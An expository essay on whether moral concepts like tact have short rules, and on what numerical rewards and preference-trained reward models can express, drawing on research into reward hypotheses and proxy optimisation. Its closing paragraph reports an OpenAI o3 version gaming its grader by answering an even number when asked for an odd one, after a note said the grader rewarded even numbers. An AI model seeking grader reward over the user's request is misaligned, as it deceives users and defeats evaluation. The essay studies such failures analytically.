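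Tsu's last objection, which comes from McDowell, concerns what Wittgenstein called a form of life, a shared background of interests, feelings and practices. In Tsu's example, an elderly man in colourful costume dances for his aged parents, and Chinese onlookers recognise an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, see what they had in common, and still not understand what was pious about them.

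Jackson, Pettit and Smith also find it incredible that people could apply one word so consistently to things with nothing in common. Tsu's counterexample is "jade", which people consistently apply to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition.

These objections are fairly strong against the claim that the cases share a single feature, but weaker against the claim that they contain some pattern. Resemblance to a typical example is also a pattern, as is a rule of thumb with exceptions, unless people have to evaluate the case to see the resemblance or the exception. The jade example may even support the other side, since a geologist with no interest in jewellery can learn to identify both minerals. The dance is a better example for Tsu, but a foreigner who also heard what people said about hundreds of other acts towards parents would have much more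 evidence. Tsu claims only to show that shapelessness remains possible, and the objections seem to show that.

### Learning without a short rule

It is easy to run together three claims in this dispute:

- The descriptive facts fix the evaluative facts. Two acts can't differ in how tactful they are unless they also differ in some other way. (Philosophers call this supervenience.)
- A short rule in neutral words picks out the tactful acts.
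- A learner can acquire the pattern from cases.

Some philosophers infer that people who learn to make moral judgements have learned a rule. *Principled Ethics*, by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, argues that the best explanation of practical wisdom is that wise people have internalised "a finite and manageable set" of principles covering all of morality. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) replies that a particularist may be able to explain how people know that an act is right without such principles. McDowell accepts supervenience but denies that it implies a neutral rule. The invented cases below show how people could learn a word that has no short rule, even if its use depends entirely on the descriptive facts.

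| Act | Does the person speak up? | Could it wait? | Do others hear? | Tactful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly telling a colleague, just before a talk, that a slide names the wrong client | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Correcting a colleague's grammar in front of a client | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saying nothing when a host mispronounces the name of a wine | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saying nothing to a friend who is about to go on television with spinach in their teeth | No | No | No | No |
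| Shouting across the office that the boss, who is leaving for a meeting, has an open zip | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Asking a shy guest, whom everyone has ignored, about their garden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loudly interrupting a dinner guest who is about to ask a new widow how her husband is | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The acts involving the slide, the grammar, the wine and the spinach fit the rule: speak up if it can't wait, and otherwise keep quiet. But the question about the garden and the shout about the zip break this rule. The shout and the interruption at dinner have the same entries in all three descriptive columns, but only the interruption is tactful. The two still differ descriptively, because the shout tells everyone something embarrassing and the interruption prevents an embarrassing question. One could therefore add that a tactful person doesn't spread awkward information.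 But it would also be tactful to tell the other guests beforehand that the widow has just lost her husband, which means deliberately spreading awkward information.

Seven cases can't prove that no short rule exists, but people don't seem to need one. Most readers would immediately say that whispering to a speaker that the microphone is still on is tactful. They could judge this by its resemblance to the quiet word about the slide, without a rule that covers the whole table. A learner with thousands of cases could compare a new one with many of them at once.

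McDowell might say that deciding which resemblances matter already takes an evaluative outlook. A trained network would test this, because it only calculates with numbers. If it could sort any new act as competent speakers do, its parameters would amount to a neutral description of tact, and the strongest form of shapelessness would be false. But the description might be billions of numbers long, and nobody could put it in a set of instructions. The articulability gap measures how much better such trained models predict people's choices than written criteria and programs do. McDowell also suggested that people might learn a neutral word for tact only by relying on their mastery of "tactful". The network would rely on other people's mastery, since it would be trained on their verdicts, but the outsider who watches what people call chaste relies on other people's mastery too.

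### Whether a machine could learn the pattern

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines can become fully competent at moral judgement. McDowell and others influenced by Aristotle hold that such competence requires moral sensitivity, a practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter and how. Graff draws on this view to argue that neither systems that follow fixed rules nor systems that learn from examples can fully acquire that skill.

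In Graff's example of a rule-based system, a healthcare robot reminds an elderly patient to take medicine, and the patient refuses. A rule might tell the robot to alert the family if missing the medicine would raise the risk of a lethal disease. But the right decision also depends on things like whether the patient can make rational decisions and how overbearing the family is. If another rule tells the robot to check that the family is "appropriately concerned", the robot then needs a way to recognize appropriate concern, which people can show in countless ways, including their tone of voice and how often they visit. This is a convincing objection to a short list of rules, for much the same reason that the rules for tact kept failing.

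Graff's argument against systems that learn from examples is less convincing. Neural networks don't need explicit rules, and Guarini (2006) trained one on 60 students' judgements about moral examples, which it extended to new examples with some accuracy. Following Wittgenstein, Graff worries that any finite set of examples can be continued in indefinitely many ways. Wittgenstein imagined people who learn an arithmetical series from examples and then continue it in bizarre ways. Graff argues that humans mostly avoid this because they share a form of life, which rests partly on biology and partly on upbringing. They naturally follow a pointing finger, and they understand what an adult means by asking "How would you feel if something like this happened to you?" A network has no such background, and typically learns only from a label marking an act as wrong. Graff points out that highly accurate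 image-recognition networks can mistake a panda for a gibbon after changes to the picture that make no real difference to a human viewer.

Graff allows that such a system could in principle learn to do the right thing often enough, but people would lose their usual grounds for thinking that it had. When someone explains why they broke a promise, listeners can often tell from the tone and timing whether that person understands what they have done. Graff argues that with a network, people have only statistics about past cases.

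Graff considers the strongest reply, which is that a larger training set would make bizarre generalisations rarer. Networks have learned to recognise images and produce fluent text, neither of which anyone could reduce to rules, so perhaps they could learn moral judgement too. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2024) also argues for building moral machines from the bottom up. Graff responds that moral situations are much harder to turn into training data, because they include sounds, gestures and shared memories. People also can't correct a network as they would a person, by using a certain tone of voice or asking it to imagine someone else's point of view.

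Language models weaken both responses. A condolence letter is already text, and the person asking for it can type in some but not all of the shared memories. The models also learn from more than labels, since their training text includes people's apologies, arguments and complaints about how others behave. A user can ask a model to imagine how the friend would feel on reading the letter, and see whether the next draft is better. Graff could fairly reply that an apology from a system trained on human apologies is weak evidence of understanding. If the same correction also improved the model's letter to a different friend with a different loss, that would be better evidence. It would still only be evidence about performance, but people rely on the same kind of evidence when they judge whether a colleague has learned from a mistake.

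The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Arguments for moral indefinability* (2019) that no ethical theory will give acceptable answers to all moral dilemmas and also be as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as people want. If Ngo is right, there is no short rule for ethics as a whole, even one that uses words such as "cruel". A model could still learn how people use those words in familiar cases, but people may not have a settled use for it to learn in unfamiliar ones. For example, they might not agree on whether it is tactful to offer a widow a chatbot that imitates her husband.

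## What a numerical reward can and cannot express

An engineer who programs a reward needs a rule that gives better behaviour a higher number, but doesn't have to define "tactful" or "warm". Many researchers assume that such a rule always exists in principle. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, according to which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when the hypothesis holds.

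Researchers usually discount later rewards, so the quantity to maximise is:

V = E[R(s₁, a₁) + γ · R(s₂, a₂) + γ² · R(s₃, a₃) + …]

As before, R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and E means the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the present situation and action, not on what happened earlier. Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, partly because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

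### Sign and size, but no kind

Suppose one condolence letter makes a woman ashamed of how rarely she visited her father, and another bores her. An engineer gives both letters a reward of −2. The number has only a sign and a size, so it can show that the letters were equally bad, but not that one caused shame and the other boredom.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of "7" gets its meaning only from the preferences between ways of behaving that the rewards jointly produce. If the engineer multiplied every reward by ten, the preferences would stay the same, and so would the meaning.

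A reward function can distinguish shame from boredom because it scores every possible letter, and the letters it penalises for shaming people differ from those it penalises for boring them. After enough penalties of both kinds, a system could learn to leave out mentions of missed visits and to cut repetition. But it wouldn't learn from the penalties that shaming someone calls for an apology and boring them usually doesn't. The engineer would have to think of that and reward the apology separately.

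The engineer could also keep two separate scores, one for shame and one for boredom. Brains may do something similar. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons respond to errors about particular features rather than all carrying the same signal. Separate scores preserve the difference between shame and boredom until the system has to choose between a letter that might shame the reader and one that might bore her. It then needs some rule for combining the scores.

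### Goals that depend on earlier choices

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine that Alice has a task in mind and must convey it to Bob, a learning agent, through rewards alone. They define a task in three ways, using the term "policy" for a rule that assigns an action to each situation:

- Alice divides the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
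- Alice ranks policies, for example as great, good or terrible, and may leave some pairs unranked.
- Alice ranks particular sequences of situations and actions. For example, she might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

For each definition, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward in some environments. One such task is for Bob to walk across a grid always in the same direction, whichever he chooses, when the situation consists only of his current position.

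A letter shows why. Its greeting and closing may both be formal or both be familiar, but the writer must not mix them. Suppose the reward scores each choice separately, with G₁ for a formal greeting, G₂ for a familiar one, C₁ for a formal closing and C₂ for a familiar one.

| Letter | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| "Dear Mrs Hallam … Yours sincerely" | G₁ + C₁ | Yes |
| "Dear Jo … Lots of love" | G₂ + C₂ | Yes |
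| "Dear Mrs Hallam … Lots of love" | G₁ + C₂ | No |
| "Dear Jo … Yours sincerely" | G₂ + C₁ | No |

Adding the totals of the two acceptable letters gives the same result as adding the totals of the two mixed ones, because each sum contains all four scores once:

(G₁ + C₁) + (G₂ + C₂) = (G₁ + C₂) + (G₂ + C₁)

Suppose both acceptable letters have the highest possible total, M. The left side is then 2M, so the right side is 2M too. Neither mixed letter can have more than M, so each must have exactly M, which makes the mixed letters optimal as well. It doesn't help to let the acceptable letters have different totals. If each of them beat both mixed letters, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. (Discounting multiplies both closing scores by γ and changes nothing in the argument.)

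For example, if each greeting scores 3 and each closing scores 2, all four combinations total 5. If the engineer raises the formal closing to 3, "Dear Jo … Yours sincerely" totals 6, more than the wholly familiar letter's 5.

The problem disappears if the reward for the closing can depend on the greeting. The engineer gives 0 for the greeting, 1 for a closing that matches it and 0 for one that doesn't. Both consistent letters then total 1 and both mixed letters total 0. This reward is still Markov as long as the situation includes the greeting. A language model's situation includes the text so far, and the model typically gets one reward for the finished letter, so the proof is no obstacle there. The proof does apply to any scorer that marks each part of a letter separately and adds up the marks, as a rubric may.

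Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions, and checked whether any reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Tactful behaviour can mean either leaving a conversation or staying in it, so the acceptable policies for tact may also differ widely from one another.

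Bowling and colleagues give the general conditions. A Markov reward exists if and only if a person's preferences satisfy five axioms, provided that the discount can vary from one step to the next. Four of them come from the classical theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
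- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under the fifth axiom, which concerns time, putting the same event before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them but can't reverse it. The letter breaks this axiom because a formal closing is better than a familiar one after a formal greeting, but worse after a familiar greeting.

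Without the fifth axiom, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history. That history is only a few hundred words for a letter but much longer for a friendship. A joke about the dead man's driving may be kind only because of something the friends said twenty years ago, and a reward function can't depend on a remark nobody recorded.

### Several values, risk and possibility

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three kinds of task that people often want done. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. A looser definition requires only that the reward make one chosen policy optimal, and such a reward always exists if the policy is deterministic and ignores history. But training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones. The stricter definition seems right for letter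 writing, since most drafts have flaws.

The simplest case is a task with several values, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace them only if it is a weighted sum:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_kR_k

This rules out several natural ways of combining values, such as maximising whichever value is least satisfied, or maximising one value while keeping another above a minimum.

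"Warm but not mawkish" sounds like a request of this type. Suppose condolence letters are scored from 0 to 10 on both warmth and restraint. In an equally weighted sum, a gushing letter with 10 and 0 ties with a balanced one with 5 and 5. The engineer could instead reward each letter with the lower of its two scores, so that the gushing letter gets 0 and the balanced one gets 5. This is a valid single reward, and it doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about a policy's average score on each value. A system that sends gushing letters half the time and cold ones (0 and 10) the other half averages 5 on both values, but nobody would want its letters, presumably because people care about each condolence letter and not about the averages.

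Some wishes depend on averages. Somebody might want a system to make as many readers laugh as possible while hurting at most 1% of them. Suppose gentle jokes amuse 20% of readers and hurt nobody, while sharp jokes amuse 60% and hurt 2%. This person would prefer the gentle jokes, because the sharp ones exceed the limit. Now suppose the system tells jokes to only half the readers. The sharp jokes then amuse 30% and hurt 1%, which is within the limit, while the gentle ones amuse only 10%, so the person would prefer the sharp jokes. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no single reward can produce both preferences.

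Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show where goals with limits violate their axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* treats this reversal as evidence against the reward hypothesis, because it regards biological drives as minimum requirements of this kind. Having many drives would not be a problem in itself, since a fixed formula can combine them. A defender of the axioms could say that the person should assign a penalty for each hurt reader, which would prevent the reversal. But this would replace the firm limit with a trade-off, and the person may have wanted the limit.

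Numerical rewards also have difficulty expressing caution about risk. A policy that reliably earns 5 has a lower average than one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise (5.5), but a cautious person may prefer it. Economists represent this preference by putting the payoffs on a curve, such as the square root, which makes the safe policy worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the totals of all possible sequences. They allow that it can work where events branch like a tree and never lead back to an earlier situation, but object that the engineer would need detailed knowledge of the environment. This objection is serious for a robot in an unfamiliar building but weaker for writing a letter, because text only gets longer and the engineer can put the scores of finished letters on whatever curve seems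 right.

Skalse and Abate also introduce modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do and not just what it does. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point. For each environment there is a reward that expresses this, but no single reward does so in every environment. Tact often depends on what someone could do, too. A considerate letter might invite the friend to stay in a way that lets her decline without embarrassment. Whether she can depends on her family and its customs, so an engineer would need a separate list of embarrassing invitations for each family.

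Reinforcement learning may still be able to handle such goals. Skalse and Abate point to special algorithms for many of them, and Abel and Ho list richer ways to represent goals, including rewards with constraints, formulas about time and small programs that produce rewards. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) sets out axioms for lexicographic goals, in which a less important value counts only when the more important ones are tied. An engineer could use such a goal to prioritize not hurting the reader over any improvement in style.

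### Values with no common scale

The completeness axiom allows indifference: somebody may be equally happy with an apple or a banana. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this from having no preference at all, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether anyone can compare justice with mercy. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that people who can't choose are sometimes torn between objectives they can't trade against each other, and that AI systems wrongly treat this as indifference or ignorance.

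Suppose the bereaved friend has asked whether her father suffered, and he did. One draft gently tells her the truth, another avoids the question, and the writer can't say that either is better. If the writer thought they were equally good, correcting a clumsy phrase in the truthful draft would make it the better one. But the writer would probably still be torn after the correction. Giving each draft a single number can't represent this, because either one number is higher or the two are equal.

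One could reply that one draft is better and the writer doesn't know which. Eckersley allows for something like this by proposing two alternatives to a single scale. The system could use a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked, or hold a degree of confidence, such as 70%, that one outcome is better.

Eckersley's main evidence comes from population ethics. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of possible populations must violate at least one of several principles that most people find compelling, because following all of them produces a cycle. Eckersley shows that at least two comparisons in the cycle must be left uncertain to avoid the contradiction. If A is definitely at least as good as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as good as C, so that comparison can't be the only uncertain one.

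Eckersley argues, correctly, that training on human feedback doesn't avoid the problem if it still ends in a complete ranking. The theorems, however, are about wellbeing across populations. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between values such as freedom, knowledge and fairness but doesn't prove that they exist. A system that can't rank its options could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, and Eckersley considers none of these ideal. For two drafts of a letter, asking the writer seems best. The writer may eventually send one of them, but a reward that ranked that draft above the other would record a preference the writer never had.

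### When nobody can write the function

Even a number that the engineer has chosen perfectly can fail to convey what kind of thing went wrong. Something else is lost when a suitable reward function exists but nobody can write it down.

Abel and colleagues provide algorithms that take a task and a finite environment and efficiently find a suitable reward, or establish that none exists. The engineer must first specify the task, though, for example by listing the acceptable policies. This is easy when there are only four combinations of greeting and closing. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of a hundred words, far too many for the engineer to list the warm ones.

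People also don't usually know what number to give. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark that "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall" is hard. They also note that if Alice thinks of her task in ordinary language, a reward may fail to convey it because the two are at such different levels of abstraction. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people who draft contracts, since both must turn their intentions into terms that somebody can implement. A ghostwriter's contract could specify a letter's length and deadline, but it would probably leave the warmth to the ghostwriter's judgement.

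An engineer who writes a reward function by hand will tend to include whatever is easy to measure and leave out the rest. One solution is to train a reward model on human choices instead.

### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), analyses what happens when a system maximises a fixed reward function that includes only some of the things a person cares about. They assume that more of each thing is always better, that limited resources eventually force trade-offs, and that each thing has a lowest possible level.

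Their first result is that if this process settles, everything the reward leaves out ends up at its lowest level. If any of it were higher, the system could still trade a little of it for more of something rewarded.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a company that recommends content to users and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The same arithmetic can apply to a condolence letter written by an AI system. Suppose the engineer rewards friendly words and shared memories, which are easy to count, but leaves out sincerity and restraint. No quality can fall below 0, and the limit of 100 represents the length of the letter and the reader's patience. The system first adds friendly words and shared memories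 until it reaches the limit, then makes room for more by reducing sincerity and restraint.

| Friendly words and memories (each) | Sincerity and restraint (each) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises at every step, but the true value peaks at 20 and then falls below where it started, so an engineer who watched only the reward would miss the decline.

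Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is more drastic. If something the reward omits can get bad enough, the true value eventually falls below any given level. The theorem also requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm when the lowest levels are fairly high. If the first draft had scored 2 for each rewarded quality and 5 for each omitted one, its true value would have been 14, and even the final letter would have been slightly better than that draft. It is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, and maximising the wrong thing can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad a letter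 can be.

Neth proposes a different condition, called actual balance. It holds when something the reward omits is currently above its lowest level, and any outcome that reduced it to that level would be worse than the present. Maximising the reward must then eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The first draft in the table meets this condition, because its true value is 18 and a letter with no sincerity can reach at most 17.3. Actual balance is easier to accept than compactness because it requires only that people can say which outcomes are better, not by how much. It still describes only where the process ends, so the engineer can't use it to predict how soon the letters will get worse.

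The assumption that more is always better doesn't fit feelings well, since extra warmth can spoil a letter. Counting restraint as a separate quality, as in the table, deals with this, but an engineer who hadn't thought of restraint would probably leave it out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the things the reward doesn't mention at their present level, and revising the reward regularly as circumstances change. Neth objects that both remedies seem to require measuring the things the engineer left out because they were hard to measure. Neth more modestly suggests stopping as soon as things seem to be getting worse, then looking for a better reward. This requires only a general sense of whether the letters are improving, which a reader may well have without being able to score sincerity. But somebody has to keep reading the letters, and the system has to let people stop it.

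## Reward models trained on human comparisons

People can often tell which of two letters is more sincere, even if they couldn't rate the sincerity of either out of ten. A reward model learns from such choices, so nobody has to write the reward function by hand.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a rater reads two condolence letters to someone whose father has died. One recalls the afternoon when the father taught two teenagers to reverse into a tiny garage. The other begins "Heaven has a new gardener" and goes on to describe flowers made of stars. The rater picks the first, and doesn't have to define "mawkish", or even know the word, to do so.

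To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each letter a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing letter A over letter B depends only on the two scores:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding 100 to every score would not change these chances, so a single score means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device.

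The reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers remove the part that outputs token probabilities and attach a new part that outputs one number. Training then reduces a penalty for each recorded choice:

penalty = −ln P(chosen letter beats rejected letter)

Suppose the rater chose the garage letter. If the network scores that letter at 1 and the gardener letter at 2, it gives the rater's choice a 27% chance, and the penalty is 1.31. With the scores swapped, the penalty is 0.31. Over many thousands of pairs, the network can keep the penalty low only by finding features that separate the chosen letters from the rejected ones. It can then score letters that no rater has seen, and developers train the letter-writing model to get high scores.

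Training on comparisons suits words like "mawkish" and "tactful" because the network learns from examples and doesn't need a rule. But the examples have to be informative. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format but nothing about subtle truthfulness. If every rejected letter mentioned angels, the network might learn only to give lower scores to letters that mention angels.

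### What a 60/40 split hides

Now suppose 100 raters compare a plain letter with one that includes a joke about the father's driving, and 60 choose the joke. The Bradley–Terry formula gives:

r(joke) − r(plain) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

Very different groups of people could produce this result.

| The 100 raters | Expected split | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards the joke and would choose it six times out of ten | 60/40 | 0.41 |
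| 60 love the joke and always choose it; 40 find it hurtful and never do | 60/40 | 0.41 |
| 20 love the joke and always choose it; 80 don't care and pick at random | 60/40 | 0.41 |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is and what they were looking for. For example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a scheme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most students slightly but does much greater harm to those who need the grant.

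The joke could do the same kind of damage. If it makes the letter 1 point better for 60 of 100 raters and 10 points worse for the other 40, it makes the letter 3.4 points worse on average. The reward model still scores the version with the joke 0.41 higher, because each rater's choice counts the same however strongly they feel.

With more than two letters, the outcome also depends on what else the raters compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others. Suppose we add the gardener letter to the other two. The 60 raters who like the joke put the plain letter second and the gardener letter last. The other 40 put the plain letter first, the gardener letter second and the joke last.

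The joke still beats both the plain letter and the gardener letter 60/40, so its average is 60%. The plain letter gets 40% against the joke but 100% against the gardener letter, for an average of 70%. The plain letter now has the highest score, which may well be a good result, since no rater ranks it last. But without the gardener letter, which no rater ranks first, the joke would have won.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also have a reason to lie. If the 60 raters pretended to prefer the gardener letter to the plain one, the plain letter's average would fall to 40% and the joke would win. The data would contain 60 false reports that the mawkish gardener letter is better than the plain one.

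Sometimes no set of scores fits the choices. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), people's preferences can form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons. Raters might prefer a first letter to a second for its warmth, the second to a third for its brevity, and the third to the first for leaving out religion. If the preferred letter wins 60/40 in each comparison, the Bradley–Terry model fits best by scoring all three equally, which predicts an even split every time.

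*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also cites a proof that choices between two answers can't reveal which types of rater are in the data, and that rankings of three or more are needed. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that asking the same people again also lets researchers estimate whether they disagree because the case is ambiguous or because they have stable differences. A rater with only a slight preference would often change their answer, while one who found the joke hurtful would reject it again.

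### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed having reward models predict a range of possible scores for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides such methods into those that predict an average and a spread, those that predict a probability for each of several grades, and those that combine several reward models.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) combines several reward models and gives each a weight. If 60% of raters prefer one of two responses, the models that prefer it should have 60% of the weight. A single model that always sides with the majority is off by 0.4 on this pair, a squared error of 0.16. Two models have no error if the one that prefers the majority's choice has a weight of 0.6 and the one that prefers the other response has a weight of 0.4. On four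 datasets, one of which used scores from other models instead of human raters, combinations of two to four models had a lower error on new requests than any single model of this kind could achieve.

That comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the combinations, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60/40 split if the two letters' scores differ by 0.41. The disagreement is lost at the next step, when training pushes the letter-writing model towards the higher-scoring letter, however small the difference. Halpern and colleagues avoid this by training a separate writing model for each reward model. A system could then show the user several answers, let the user choose a model, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights. For a condolence letter, the user should probably choose, because a random pick might send the joke to a grieving friend.

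*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which may form one cluster or several. The paper also measures how often human raters disagree. In MultiPref, a dataset with about four raters per pair, at least two raters took opposite sides on overall quality for 45.64% of the pairs. On harmlessness, all the raters agreed 87.11% of the time.

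The model's predictions matched people's disagreements only roughly. Wang and colleagues tested it on answers that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Its scores split into separate clusters for 63.2% of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of those whose ratings were within a point of one another. Each answer had only a few ratings, so some real disagreements may not have shown up.

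Developers still need a single number to train a language model in the usual way. Wang and colleagues get it by averaging the scores, which hides the split again. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diverse views can still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target. Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.4 times the spread from the average, which lowers the scores of answers that divide people. This would favour the plain letter over the joke, but it improved accuracy by at most 0.38 percentage points in their tests of choosing the best of several answers.

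### What a choice leaves out

Even a perfect record of people's comparisons would leave out their reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preference is an extremely thin concept, since it only places one option above another. Saying that someone prefers one letter to another may mean that they tend to choose it, like it more, or judge it better all things considered. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a developer who doesn't know the reasons is unlikely to predict what people would endorse in new cases.

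For example, two raters might both reject the gardener letter, one because it is mawkish and the other because they are an atheist and object to its mention of heaven. If they then had to choose between a restrained letter that quotes a psalm and a gushing one with no religion in it, they might well disagree.

Edelman and colleagues add that choices mix people's values with impulse, social pressure, addiction and fads. A rater at the end of a long shift may pick the shorter letter out of habit, and another may pick the one with a prayer because they feel they ought to. Economists and philosophers have suggested fixes such as discarding choices that people make under conditions like addiction, correcting for biases, or asking people which preferences they would like to have. Edelman and colleagues reply that each fix needs a value judgement from outside the preferences. A developer who discards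 the tired rater's choices but keeps a grieving rater's has to decide that, of the two conditions, only tiredness distorts judgement.

Developers face the same problem when they decide what to ask. To find out whether someone values integrity, they could ask about conflicts between telling the truth and being kind, but they would have to understand integrity already to know that these are good questions.

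Edelman and colleagues also object that preferences make moral disagreements look like differences in taste. One group might defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on harmful speech to protect dignity and safety. The groups could argue about these reasons and perhaps change each other's minds, but a preference model records only that they rank the options differently. Edelman and colleagues would replace such rankings with their thick models of value.

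### Choices as evidence

These objections are strongest against the idea that an AI system should simply satisfy people's preferences. Developers usually ask raters how well an answer follows the instructions or whether it is harmful, not what they want from life. Despite their criticisms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a better way to understand the replies, as "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements from which a machine can learn a standard such as helpfulness.

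A rater who answers the question "Which letter is less mawkish?" applies a concept, regardless of which letter they would rather receive. The rater still doesn't explain the choice, but the question narrows the possible reasons for it. That narrowing depends on the word "mawkish", so language conveys part of the information.

Many choices can also show what a single choice can't. If raters pick the warmer letter whether it is long or short, length doesn't explain their choices. The letter with the psalm would separate the rater who dislikes mawkishness from the one who dislikes religion. Somebody has to think of including that letter, as Edelman and colleagues would point out, but this only shows that comparisons require some prior understanding of values. Developers have that understanding, and the reward model may start with some of it from pretraining. Written criteria also lose information,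 and the CreativePreferences study examines how much of people's choices such criteria fail to predict.

What a reward model can learn from human comparisons depends on the question and the raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine most people saying they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories. Those answers are good evidence about what people would enjoy, but poor evidence about whether anyone should build the model. Raters can also be bad judges of the quality in question. If most of them don't notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their judgements of harm won't learn to avoid such tropes. Raters who enjoy flattery may also reward it.

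Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from among the people most affected or, when people disagree sharply, following whoever objects most strongly. For condolence letters, developers could ask people who have recently lost a parent. If they followed the strongest objection, they would leave out the joke that hurt 40 of the 100 raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect a reward model to be useful only in the kind of situation its raters judged. A model trained on ratings of condolence letters might score funeral speeches inaccurately.

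### The value or the scorer's verdict

Even if the reward model has learned exactly what raters mean by "mawkish", the letter-writing model could learn either to avoid mawkishness or to write whatever the reward model will rate highly. Both lead to the same letters as long as the reward model gives mawkish letters lower scores.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell these apart in models that write code. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is anything that scores or monitors the model's output. In one case, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number. A stray note beside the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

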